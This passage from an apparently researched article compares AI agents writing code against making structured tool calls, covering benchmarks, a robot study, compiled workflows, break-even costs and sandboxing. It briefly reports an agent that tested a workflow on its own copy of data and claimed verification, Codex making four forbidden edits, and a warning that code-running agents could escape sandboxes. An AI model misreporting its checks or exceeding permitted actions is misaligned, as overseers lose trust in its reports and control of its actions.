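| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepsearchQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepsearchQA, Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

The average gain is 11 percentage points, with 24% fewer input tokens. But the model must write the filtering code, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. After weighting tokens by price, Anthropic found that the bill fell for Sonnet and rose for Opus. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the feature, although it also published the customer-service result, where code brought no gain.

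Anthropic attributes that result to the structure of the task. A program saves nothing if the model must consider each result before choosing the next call. With only a few calls and short results, the overhead of starting the container and writing the program can exceed the savings. OpenAI likewise recommends direct calls for single lookups, for answers that must preserve their citations, and for searches in which each result should influence the next decision. This is compatible with Anthropic listing search among the best uses for code, because code can remove the irrelevant parts of 30 web pages, and the model can then read the rest and decide what to look for next.

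### A robot study

Controlling a robot is a harder test of model-written code, because a gripper can miss or drop things and the code has to handle these failures. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of having OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots. Both gave the model the same basic operations, such as moving the arm, closing the gripper and locating a named object in a camera image, and learned skills, which are separate neural networks that attempt a whole movement such as picking up a bowl. In one version, the model requested these operations through tool calls and received three camera images after every movement. In the other, called PyRUA-Lean, it wrote short pieces of Python called cells. Variables lasted from one cell to the next, and the model received only what it printed and the images it asked for.

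The team tested each version once on 700 instances, made up of 140 tasks with five starting arrangements each. The model could run up to 40 times per attempt, or 100 in the most complex tasks, and could not remember earlier attempts. It succeeded in 71.7% of instances with code and 63.1% with tool calls. It solved 96 instances only with code and 36 only with tool calls. In the instances that both versions solved, using code reduced the number of model runs from 17.0 to 8.7 and input tokens by 65%, from 788,000 to 276,000. The cost fell by 55%, from $1.63 to $0.74, less than the drop in tokens partly because text the model has already read is billed at a discount.

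Code did better in every group of tasks, but the savings varied widely. The last two columns show how many times more input tokens the tool-calling version used:

| Tasks | Success with tool calls | Success with code | Token ratio, solved by both | Token ratio, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 83.0% | 94.0% | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 60.0% | 69.2% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| RoboCasa365, short tasks | 78.9% | 86.7% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
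| RoboCasa365, long tasks | 34.4% | 39.4% | 2.0 | 1.6 |

On the short kitchen tasks, code cost about as much as tool calls once failed attempts were included ($0.96 and $0.94 per attempt, respectively). A learned skill often performs most of the task, which leaves little for a program to coordinate.

Si and colleagues then went through the 11,145 cells to find out what the model had done with its freedom. In 19% of them it made one action depend on the result of an earlier one. Slightly simplified, one of these cells reads:

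```python
approach = robo.move_to(above_bowl)
if approach.reached and not robo.done:
    robo.pi0_pick("pick up the black bowl")
if not robo.done:
    robo.show("agentview")
```

The arm tries to grasp the bowl only if the gripper is above it, and the model asks for a picture only if the task is unfinished. With tool calls, the model has to run again for each of these steps. Other cells repeated a learned skill until the task succeeded (8%) or calculated something that no tool offered (30%). In one run, the model used a map of coordinates to find the lowest point of a bowl and work out how far to lower it onto a plate. The model also wrote its own functions. One lowered the arm in steps of eight millimetres and stopped if the arm drifted sideways, and the model used it again in the next cell. In about a third of all cells, however, the model took one step and looked at the result, as it would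 with a tool call.

Two of the instances that only code solved show how this helped. In one, both versions dropped a moka pot that belonged on a stove. The tool-calling version tried the learned grasping skill four times and gave up. The code version picked up the pot, calculated its tilt from the shape of its lid, turned it upright and put it on the burner. Its first attempt at the calculation raised an error because the numbers were in the wrong format, and the next cell converted them. In the other instance, the tool-calling version pulled the handle of a cabinet door a few centimetres at a time until it had used up its 40 runs. The code version calculated the position of the hinge from three positions of the handle and pulled the door along the resulting arc in a single cell.

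The success rates depend heavily on the limit of 40 runs, which applies to model runs rather than robot movements. Code can fit several movements into one run, so it gets more done within the limit. In 52 of the 96 instances that only code solved, the tool-calling version had reached the limit. If it had solved all 52 with more runs, code's lead would have shrunk from 60 instances to 8, or about one percentage point. In the other 44, the tool-calling version stopped on its own, and in about a quarter of those the difference was luck, because the same learned skill worked in one attempt and failed in the other. The study shows clearly that code gets more done in a limited number of runs, but it gives weaker evidence that code would win without a limit.

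Receiving fewer images does not explain code's lead. When Si and colleagues made the tool-calling version also receive images only on request, its success rate on LIBERO-PRO fell from 83.0% to 68.5%. The written guides that came with some of the tasks hurt the tool-calling version's performance. On RoboTwin 2.0, code led by 26 points without the learned skills, but by only 6 once the team removed the guides as well.

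On a benchmark called RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra wrote code without any learned skills for movement and succeeded in 51.6% of attempts on average, compared with 32.3% for the best system on the public leaderboard. The same model succeeded in 22.5% of attempts in another team's study, where it chose one target position for the arm at a time, but that setup also lacked the tool for locating objects and used less reasoning. Code did worse than direct control on a task that requires the robot to press a button a given number of times. Direct control succeeded 70% of the time and code never did, possibly because the program received no feedback on whether a press had worked.

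The study also supports CodeAct's approach, in which the model looks at each result before writing more code. Before training, a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, typically wrote nine cells at once, before seeing the result of the first. Si and colleagues trained it on 45 instances and rewarded only success. It learned to write one cell at a time, and its success rate on unseen tasks rose from 18.8% to 44.1%.

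### More freedom and more ways to fail

The developer's software can check a single structured tool call before it runs. The program that looks for cracked lamps makes 401 calls before the model sees any output. If the manager had also asked for refunds and the model had got the `if` line wrong, the program could have paid hundreds of customers by then.

The model can't check data that never enters its context. The budget program adds up every item that `get_expenses` returns. If the list includes a new laptop, the program counts it as travel, and a model that reads only the final names can't detect the mistake. In 2024, Wang and colleagues observed a related problem in which models sometimes made up the content of a variable they had never printed. They also warned that an agent free to run code might, in the worst case, break out of its sandbox.

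Supporters of code policies reply that the environment a program runs in can remove most of this freedom. In Varda and Pai's design, the sandbox has no internet access, and the program can reach the outside world only through the tools it has been given. The passwords for those tools stay outside the sandbox, where Cloudflare's software adds them to each request, so the model cannot write a program that leaks them. OpenAI's environment has no direct network access, no general file system and no way to start other programs. *Codemode*, Cloudflare's documentation for the current version of its design, describes a 30-second limit on each program, which stops endless loops.

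Stubs that specify the type of every argument can rule out more errors. Monty, an interpreter from the Python toolmaker Pydantic, checks a program against the stubs before running it. The check takes about five milliseconds for a short example. If the shop's stub requires a refund to be a number, Monty can reject a program that passes the text `"38.50"` instead, before the program issues any refund.

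But neither a sandbox nor a type check would stop a refund program that leaves out `check_eligibility`, because every call in it has the right type and the payment goes through a tool the shop provided. Vendors deal with this by keeping some tools out of programs. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for anything that changes data or needs approval, and Cloudflare prevents generated code from calling tools that require a person's approval. Under such rules, the lamp shop could let programs search its orders and check eligibility, but the model would have to request each refund in a separate, direct call.

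## The case for generating code once and then fixing it

Vendors restrict generated programs because nobody reads them before they run. The lamp shop could avoid this problem by having a model write the refund program once. Staff would read the program and test it on old orders, and every later refund would use the same file. At run time, the program would behave like a handcrafted policy. Imprint's reviewed scripts and the model-drafted blueprints of Qiu and colleagues already work this way.

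### Compiled AI

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, built a system of this kind for regulated work such as healthcare administration. In their main example, an insurer has to decide whether to pay for a GLP-1 drug, a medicine for diabetes and obesity. A person first writes a specification, shortened here:

```yaml
input: patient_chart_summary
steps:
  - name: extract_clinical_factors     # a model reads the chart
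    fields: [has_type_2_diabetes, blood_sugar, bmi, other_treatment_failed]
    validation: bmi > 10 AND bmi < 100
  - name: evaluate_coverage            # ordinary code decides
    logic: |
      IF has_type_2_diabetes THEN APPROVE
      ELSE IF bmi >= 30 AND other_treatment_failed THEN APPROVE
      ELSE DENY
```

The system picks a tested template for this type of job and adds ready-made modules for tasks such as reading a database or retrying a failed web request. The model writes only the business logic, usually 20 to 50 lines, so it has little opportunity to invent a database call. The finished program still calls a model to read each chart, because charts are free text, but it decides on coverage with `if` statements.

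Before anyone can use the program, it has to pass four automatic checks:

1. **Security:** scanners look for known weaknesses, such as passwords in the code.
2. **Syntax:** other tools parse the code and check its types.
3. **Execution:** the program runs in a sandbox on prepared inputs.
4. **Accuracy:** the system compares the program's outputs with answers known to be correct.

If the program fails a check, the model receives the error and writes a new version. The project's code repository, XY-Corp's *Compiled AI*, sets a limit of five attempts. None of the four checks involves a person, so a company that wants human review has to add it.

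Trooskens and colleagues tested the system on 400 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, where the task is to pick the right function and extract its arguments from a request in ordinary language. The system produced a correct program for 384 of them (96%). All the programs passed the syntax and execution checks on the first attempt. The accuracy check caught the 16 incorrect programs, which would otherwise have run without errors and returned wrong values.

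The three baselines all used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, for every request. One called it directly, and the other two called it through LangChain and AutoGen, two frameworks for building agents:

| Method | Tokens to generate the program | Tokens per request | Tokens for 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled AI | 9,600 | 0 | 9,600 |
| Direct calls | 0 | 552 | 552,000 |
| LangChain | 0 | 740 | 740,000 |
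| AutoGen | 0 | 805 | 805,000 |

At 1,000 requests, the fixed program uses 57 times fewer tokens than direct calls and 84 times fewer than AutoGen. It also answers in 4.5 milliseconds, versus about two seconds for a direct call. But the totals in the last column are the figure for one request multiplied by 1,000. The paper reports no test of whether a program generated for one request also handles differently worded ones, and a company would need that evidence before reusing the program 1,000 times. It also gives no success rates for the three baselines on these requests.

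A second test, on 5,680 invoices from many vendors, shows why some fixed programs still need a model. A fixed program with no model calls found only 20.3% of the key fields, such as the invoice number and the total. A fixed one that called the model to extract the fields found 80.0%, the same as calling the model directly, and did better on individual line items (80.4% compared with 74.5%). Its median time was less than half that of direct calls, but retries raised its average above ten seconds.

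### When a fixed program pays for itself

Suppose it costs *G* to generate and check a program, *c* to do the job once with a model in charge, and *r* to run the fixed program once. After *n* runs, the model has cost *cn* and the fixed program *G* + *rn*. The two are equal when

*n* = *G* / (*c* − *r*).

For the function-calling test, the break-even point is 9,600 / (552 − 0), or about 17 requests. It is 13 against LangChain and 12 against AutoGen. If the model needed all five attempts and each used 9,600 tokens, the break-even point against direct calls would rise to 87. A program that calls a model at run time, like the one for invoices, has a higher *r*. If *r* is as large as *c*, the program never makes up for the tokens used to generate it.

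García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, measured all three quantities in dollars. They first had an agent carry out three kinds of task in a set of simulated apps, 14 to 17 times each. The tasks were to follow popular music artists of a given genre, to move one alarm and switch off the rest, and to delete songs released before or after a given year. A second agent, using the same model, then read the recordings and wrote a fixed workflow for each task. *G* covers both the recorded runs and the writing:

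| Task | *G* | *c* | *r* | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | $0.110 | $0.00225 | $0.00002 | 50 runs |
| Alarms | $0.063 | $0.00157 | $0.00003 | 41 runs |
| Songs | $0.126 | $0.00411 | $0 | 31 runs |

On 30 new instances, the workflows succeeded every time and the agent 29 times. A workflow typically took 0.6 seconds and the agent 46.

Neither calculation includes a human reviewer's time, which can easily cost more than everything else. If a reviewer who earns $50 an hour spends half an hour reading the song program, *G* rises from 13 cents to about $25, and the break-even point rises from 31 runs to about 6,100. With Opus 4.5, which cost Trooskens and colleagues about two cents per direct call, the same review would pay for itself after about 1,200 requests. If all model prices fall by half, the break-even point without a reviewer stays the same, but it takes twice as many runs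 to pay for the review because each run saves half as much. A large insurer would still handle enough requests within days, but a small shop might not.

The count of runs towards breaking even also restarts whenever the team has to regenerate the program. A program that needs 50 runs to break even will never do so if the team has to regenerate it every 40 runs.

Generating and testing a program for a job that comes up only once usually costs more than it saves. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model write and test a new program for each task on a website. This cost about $0.70 per task, twice as much as using an agent with access to the same website functions. They suggest storing the programs for common tasks, which would spread the cost over many runs.

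### Programs made from recorded runs

A program written from a recording of what an agent did once also has to work when the details change. When García-Carrasco and colleagues gave the second agent a single recording, the artist workflow succeeded on all ten new instances, but the alarm workflow succeeded on only four and the song workflow on two. A single recording shows the alarm moving in one direction, with no sign that the next user may want the opposite. With three recordings, all the workflows succeeded on all ten instances. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the full set of recordings included every instruction used in the new instances. Only the data, such as the user's songs and alarms, were new.

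Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2026) also found in *FlashScript* that programs written from one run often failed on new instances. The programs did much better when the model also saw the general form of the request, with blanks for the details that vary. On 120 data-analysis tasks, repeated three times, these programs were always correct and made the same tool calls each time, while an ordinary agent was correct 89% of the time. They used about 320 input tokens per run, compared with the agent's 22,000. Part of this lead may come from using a stronger model, since Opus 5.5 wrote the programs and the agent ran on the much smaller Haiku 4.5. But being able to use a stronger model is also an advantage of this approach, because a company that generates a program only once can afford to use its best model.

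Turning a run into a program can also reveal hidden mistakes. One request in this study depended on a figure's percentage growth, but the agent in the recorded run had compared totals instead. Both methods gave the same answer, so the grader accepted the run. When the team turned this run into written instructions for an agent, the instructions included the mistake, and the agent's accuracy on that type of request was 67%, compared with 87% without instructions. To write the program, the model first had to set out a plan, and while doing so it found and corrected the mistake.

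Sometimes the recordings don't contain enough information to write a safe program. El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, had recordings of an agent changing a playlist to match a to-do list, but the data no longer showed whether the agent had added or removed the songs, so their system refused to produce a program. For a second task, requesting money from a friend, they built a workflow from two recordings at a time and tried it on a third. It worked in two of the three cases. In the other, the friend appeared only in the phone's contacts, which had not been checked in either recording, and the workflow stopped without sending a request. The test was very small, and El Yadouni and Li hand-wrote some of the code that interprets the requests.

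The same recordings can also produce different programs. García-Carrasco and colleagues generated the artist workflow three times and got versions with 20, 15 and 19 steps. All three worked, but a person who had reviewed the first would have to review the second from scratch.

### Saving parts of programs

Some systems keep only pieces of code. *ToolCoder* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) had a model write a new program for every request but saved any function that ran successfully so that later programs could use it. With the small model gpt-4o-mini, saving functions raised the success rate from 79% to 88% on music tasks and from 83% to 85% on film tasks. The model still chooses the order of the steps each time, so a reviewer who approved the saved functions would not know what the next program does with them.

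Newer models seem to gain less from saved code. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), agents built on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote their own tools and reused 44% to 100% of them in later tasks. The reused tools worked about as often as new code with Opus 4.8, but less often with GPT-5.5 (80% versus 86% on one of the two benchmarks). The agents chose when to reuse a tool, so they may have used saved tools for the harder steps.

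A function can also run without an error and still not do its job. In *PreAct*, Li (2026) turned an agent's successful runs on phones, desktops and websites into reusable programs. Some of these programs reached their last step without completing the task, for example by pressing "Save" on a contact form without entering the name. Li therefore ran each new program again from a clean start and stored it only if a separate evaluator confirmed the result. The agent got better at repeated tasks with this check but worse without it, as faulty programs accumulated. The stored programs ran 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent.

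### Untested inputs and changing tools

Li could use the benchmark's own evaluator, but most companies have to write their own tests, and tests written by a model may be too weak. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) found that agents' tests did not always cover a feature's full behaviour, and that checking large programs was a bigger obstacle than writing them. A model may also test the wrong thing. In an early experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the agent that wrote the workflow built its own copy of the artists it had seen in the recordings, ran the workflow on the copy and reported that it had verified the result. The team then added a rule that a program must get its data from the real system.

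Even careful tests contain the assumptions of whoever wrote them. Chow and colleagues describe a shopping website whose documentation lists the quantity as optional when adding an item to a wishlist. A program that leaves it out passes every test against a simulated site, but the real site returns an error. Their system then sends the error message to the model, which rewrites the program.

A program that worked last month can also fail because a tool has changed. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes how Microsoft's cloud network team deals with this. An agent investigates each new kind of incident. After ten successful runs with mostly the same actions, the system turns the procedure into a program that calls a model only at certain steps. After another 50 successful runs and a human review, it can replace those steps with ordinary code. Once, a firmware update changed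 a command's output format, and a fixed program could no longer read the output. The system automatically went back to the version with model calls, which could handle the new format, and restored the fixed program after a series of clean runs. Within eight months, programs without model calls handled about 45% of runs. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents doubled, although Malik notes that this was not a controlled comparison.

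The firmware update was easy to detect because the program failed. Suppose instead that the lamp shop's `get_order` tool starts returning amounts in cents while `issue_refund` still expects dollars. The fixed program would refund $3,850 for a $38.50 lamp, with no error message. A limit inside `issue_refund` or a nightly rerun of the tests against the live tools could catch this, but somebody has to think of it in advance.

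Human review before deployment helps only if the reviewer understands the program. Cyclomatic complexity, a measure of the number of separate paths through the code, averaged 23.8 for the programs in *Compiled AI*, compared with 8 for code written by people. Reviewers also can't rely on scanners alone for security, because an automatic code check missed five of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs in a separate test.

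The paper's insurance example shows how easily a reviewer could overlook a missing check. The specification requires a body mass index between 10 and 100, but the main program printed in the paper checks the range of the blood sugar value instead. The body mass index check may be in the extraction step, which the paper does not print. If it isn't there, a model that misreads 29.0 as 290 could get the drug approved for a patient who does not qualify. The approval rules match the specification, so a reviewer who compared only those would find nothing wrong.

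## Trials of generated code against structured tool calls

When jobs vary too much for a fixed program, the model has to choose the steps, and the developer has to decide whether the model writes them as code or as structured calls. Several teams compared the two formats in 2026. The model chose the steps in both versions of every trial, so none of the trials tested a handcrafted policy.

### Writing the calls correctly

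Patel and colleagues tested the most models. They took 14 from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between November 2024 and July 2026, and gave each of them 309 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. One request, for example, asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. In one version the model wrote a JSON call for each function it needed. In the other it wrote a Python script that called the same functions through stubs. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required call with the right arguments. A script that crashed scored zero, and the model had no chance to repair it. Averaged by group, the scores were:

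| Models | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Five Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4-mini | 81.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| All 14 | 78.6% | 77.0% |

Of the 14 models, ten did better with code than with JSON, Claude Opus 4.8 did equally well with both, and three did much worse with code. Those three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, which crashed any script longer than one line. With them included, the average is slightly higher for JSON. Without them, code leads by 82.3% to 78.0%. A developer would notice such a fault within the first few scripts, so the number of models that did at least as well with code is a better guide than the average for choosing a format for one particular model.

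Most of the leads are small. With 309 requests, each score has a margin of error of about four to five points, and Patel and colleagues do not claim that any single model's result is statistically significant. The largest leads, 10.6 points each, belong to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, but both models were weak in JSON. Sol got 72.2% of the requests right in JSON and 82.8% in code, which is about the same as the 81.9% that GPT-4o, a model 20 months older, got right in JSON. Patel and colleagues do not explain why OpenAI's newer models do worse in JSON. They acknowledge that the benchmark's answer key may contain errors, which could hurt one format or one model more than another.

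### Chains, large batches and crowded contexts

Patel and colleagues also ran three smaller tests of situations where people expect code to help. One used 52 chains of two to 20 calls, in which each call needs a value from the one before. A short example asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then the perimeter of a square whose sides have that length. A real tool would return 43.98 for the circumference, but the test's stubs only echoed their arguments, so the model had to work out the number itself. Its script calculated `circ = 2 * math.pi * 7` and passed the result to the second function. Python does the arithmetic here, which gives code an advantage that has little to do with chaining.

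Even so, code did better than JSON for only six models, worse for seven and equally well for one. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 80.8% to 96.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1%. The paper's table of chain results contradicts its statement that code matched or beat JSON in every one of the smaller tests for all five Anthropic models and the three GPT-5.6 models. In the table, code did worse for Haiku 4.5 and, by smaller margins, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Code led by 18.8 points on the longest chains, those with 12 or more calls, but this result rests on very few tasks, since only ten chains had 13 or more. The gain in speed is clearer. Code was faster for 13 of the 14 models, typically taking about half as long, because the model did not have to run again for every link in the chain. GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long with code because it reasoned at length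 before writing its script.

The test of large batches contained 32 tasks, each with 7 to 48 independent calls, such as looking up the populations of a list of countries. It was too easy to separate most of the models, ten of which made every call in both formats. GPT-5 made all the calls in 71.9% of the tasks with JSON and 96.9% with code. With JSON, it began to omit calls when a task had more than 13. Patel and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 longer lists to find out where it would fail. With JSON, it completed every task up to 70 calls, 75% of the tasks at 72 calls and none at 100. With code, it made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol also made all 100 calls with JSON, so the limit depends on the model and is not inherent to JSON. Below about 26 calls, code used more tokens than JSON because the instructions for writing scripts add a fixed number of tokens. At 48 calls, code used 3,535 tokens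 and JSON used 5,097.

Patel and colleagues tested crowded contexts by giving the models 31 requests twice, once with only the relevant function descriptions and once with 128 descriptions, most of them irrelevant. The average score fell from 83.6% to 81.3% with JSON and rose from 72.6% to 78.1% with code. These results only weakly support the team's conclusion that code holds up better in a crowded context. JSON still scored higher with 128 descriptions, and its drop of 2.3 points is less than one request per model. More than nine tenths of code's rise came from the three models that had trouble with line breaks, and irrelevant descriptions are unlikely to have made the other models better at the task. None of the five Anthropic models did better with code than with JSON in either condition.

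### Completing whole tasks

A model that writes correct calls may still fail to finish a job. Rai tested whole jobs in his mock company, where the tools return data and change records, and a program checks the company's records afterwards instead of trusting the model's report. He also pre-registered the trial, which means that he wrote down the hypotheses, the settings and the method of analysis before he ran the agents on a sealed set of 119 tasks. "Tokens" in this table covers everything the model read and wrote for an average task:

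| Model | Success with JSON | Success with code | Tokens with JSON | Tokens with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

However, these versions also differed in how the agent got its tools. With JSON, it received the descriptions of all 42 tools at the start, while with code it searched for the tools it needed and loaded only those. Some of the saving in tokens therefore comes from the search. Another pair of runs in the same trial comes closer to isolating the format. A small model first picked out the few tools that a task seemed to need, and the agent received only these, either as JSON tools or as stubs. Success was still higher with code than with JSON, at 98.3% against 82.4% for Qwen, 93.3% against 86.6% for Gemma, and 67.2% against 56.3% for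 Nemotron. Code also used at least 60% fewer tokens with each model. The code version could switch to JSON calls when the small model had missed a tool, and it did so in 13% of Nemotron's runs and almost never with the other two.

The certainty of these leads depends on whether the tasks count as independent evidence. To estimate the role of chance, Rai first drew 119 tasks at random from the 119, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the formats. He did this 10,000 times. If code came out ahead in nearly all of these draws, chance was an unlikely explanation. This method treats the tasks as independent, but Rai had generated all 119 from 21 templates by filling in different details. An agent that misunderstands one task is likely to misunderstand the five or so others from the same template, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them would. After seeing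 the results, Rai repeated the analysis by drawing whole templates instead of single tasks, an approach he considers easier to defend.

Rai also applied both methods to a score that combines task success with deductions for tokens and time, where 10,000 tokens count as much as ten percentage points of success. Code's lead over ordinary JSON calls held up under both methods for Qwen and Nemotron, but under neither for Gemma. When the small model had picked the tools beforehand, code's lead was significant for all three models when he drew single tasks, but only for Qwen when he drew templates. These results also depend on the weight given to tokens, because about three fifths of Qwen's gain on the combined score and more than three quarters of Nemotron's came from using fewer tokens rather than finishing more tasks.

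All three are fairly small models that Rai ran on his own machine in compressed form, with their reasoning switched off. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, on 323 tasks in simulations of a video game, a music service and a meeting planner. One task is to call an urgent meeting of four employees. The agent has to work out who has served longest in two departments, find the first hour when all four are free, and book the smallest room that holds them. Each attempt started with a fresh copy of the database and counted as a success only if every record was right at the end. An average task involved 25 changes. In one failed attempt, a model met seven of eight conditions for tidying a player's friends list, but it had first marked the wrong side of a friendship as a favourite and never removed the mark.

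The test ran agents with only ordinary tool calls, then with the option to also run Python that called the same tools. Access to Python raised average success from 54.6% to about 64%, and all 11 models improved, by between 3 and 20 percentage points. Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 68.8% to 81.1%, moving it from third place to first, while its cost per task fell from $3.40 to $0.83. It also became more consistent, solving 68.7% of the tasks in all three attempts with code, compared with 50.8% without it.

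The models in this trial could either write code or make direct calls. The leading ones used code nearly everywhere, and Opus 4.8 ran it in every attempt at 99% of the tasks. A more serious concern is how the team made the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them using the same code tool, and the team then removed those that a weak model solved easily. This probably left a higher share of tasks that suit code than a company would meet day to day. The nine-point gain may therefore be larger than most companies would see, although it is hard to attribute an improvement in all 11 models to the choice of tasks alone.

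*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in quality between generated code and structured tool calls. The tests used ten real MCP servers for subjects such as mathematics, unit conversion, Wikipedia and Reddit. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each attempted 34 tasks, of which 20 involved one server, ten involved two and four involved three. An agent often needed dozens of rounds with structured calls, but with code it usually wrote one program, ran it and read the result, using fewer tokens and less time on average. A few of the code runs were very slow, mostly because the agent spent a long time looking for tools.

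Typical task-completion scores were similar in both formats when tasks involved one or two servers. Code scored lower on some of the three-server tasks, and Felendler and colleagues traced this to programs with a wrong overall plan, such as one missing a branch. An agent that makes one call at a time can recover from such a mistake more easily. The trial had only four three-server tasks, too few to show how common the problem is. Its scores are also less reliable than those of Rai or Zheng and colleagues because three GPT-4o judges rated the answers, and a judge may accept a convincing answer that a check of the records would reject.

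### What each format costs

Coding agents are a special case because they can nearly always run code already. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested whether such agents need any other tools by comparing three sets of tools in Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5. The first set was the agent's normal tools, including separate ones for searching and editing files. The second kept the command line and the tools for reading files but removed those for editing. The third had a single tool that ran Python or shell commands and remembered variables between runs. Each agent attempted every task three times with each set. There were 93 computation tasks, such as processing a data file, and 100 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software.

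The table compares the single code tool with whichever of the other sets was cheaper:

| Tasks and agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation, Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% |
| Software repair, Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% |
| Software repair, Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

Chance could explain all of the differences in pass rate and two of the four changes in cost (−6.7% and +14.4%), but not the other two. On most tasks, an agent either passed all nine attempts or failed all nine, whatever tools it had.

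The two agents had opposite results on software repair because they work with files differently. Claude Code normally changes a line with its editing tool. Without that tool, the model had to write a script for every edit, and it produced 40% more output tokens. Most of the extra cost came from failed runs. On the 49 tasks that Claude usually solved with every set of tools, the single code tool cost only 4% more. Codex combined several lookups in one script, which reduced its tool calls from 23 to 17 per run. It also wrote searches that returned less text. In one repair, a broad keyword search with the normal tools returned about 40,000 characters, mostly from irrelevant files, while the search in the script returned about 1,500.

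Yang and colleagues could switch off Claude Code's other tools, but could only instruct Codex not to use its editing tool. Codex mostly complied, making four forbidden edits with the single code tool, compared with 344 edits with the normal set. Because every version could run code, the trial didn't test what happens when an agent has to choose between code and JSON for tools such as `get_order`. Its results do show that a saving measured with one agent may not carry over to another.

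*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which seven agent programs did the same small job on GitHub, which was to find an issue, change a file and open a pull request. Each agent worked either with GitHub's MCP server, which offers 44 tools, or with ordinary shell commands. In 13 matched pairs of runs, the MCP version used 0.43 to 29 times as many input tokens as the shell version. The choice of agent program had a larger and more consistent effect. When all seven used only the shell, two minimal programs were 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five.

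Alier Forment and colleagues also found that agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use, so a trial that doesn't record the actual calls may be comparing two mixtures of interfaces. Small mistakes by the researchers can also distort the result. In one setup, an incorrectly written setting kept the MCP server from logging in to GitHub. The agent tried its tools, completed what it could and reported back. Only its closing message showed any sign of a technical fault. At first, more than 40% of the money spent on MCP runs seemed to have gone to failed work. After the researchers corrected the setting and repeated the runs, the share was 12.9%.

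The cost of JSON also depends on whether the model requests several tools at once. In the trial by Zheng and colleagues, Grok-4.5 and Seed-2.1-Pro requested about two tools per round without code and used an average of 1.18 million tokens per task. Models that requested at least four per round averaged 0.44 million. Code raised Grok-4.5's accuracy by only three points but cut its cost from $0.50 to $0.14 per task. A developer who finds that code saves a lot of money may therefore have a model that batches its calls poorly, and could get part of the same saving by switching to one that batches them better.

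### Which tasks suit which format

The differences in accuracy depend on what an agent has to do with the results of its calls. Felendler and colleagues concluded from their runs that the way the calls depended on each other mattered more than the choice of model. Code did well when one call led to many independent ones, because a program can make them all and combine the answers. Structured tool calls did well when the agent had to judge the meaning of a result before continuing. For example, it is difficult to write an `if` statement that decides which of several Reddit threads are relevant.

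*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested a single step of this process by giving 15 models a JSON result from a tool and a question about it. The models answered either by reading the result or by writing Python to extract the answer. All 15 did better with Python when the question required filtering or adding up values. When the answer only had to be copied from the right field, such as an email address, writing a program added a chance of error and saved no work, and ten of the 15 did better by reading.

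The tasks of Zheng and colleagues show the same tendency, but less strongly. Giving the agents code added 10.6 points on tasks that required filtering by several conditions, 10.1 points on tasks that required collecting a complete set of records, and 7.6 points on tasks where the difficulty was an exact threshold, such as whether a room was just large enough. Zheng and colleagues infer that code helps with computation more than with reasoning, but a gap of three points is weak evidence for this, especially since most tasks belonged to more than one category. Tasks in which later steps depended on earlier results improved by 8.7 points. Since these tools returned real data, this result is better evidence about chains of dependent steps than the test in which the model had to calculate every intermediate value itself.

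All of these findings support using code for the search for cracked lamps, which involves many independent lookups and a simple filter. Structured calls suit a customer's long and contradictory complaint, because the agent has to interpret each answer before deciding what to look up next. A loop like CodeAct's suits the many jobs that contain both kinds of work.

### Newer models and better-trained ones

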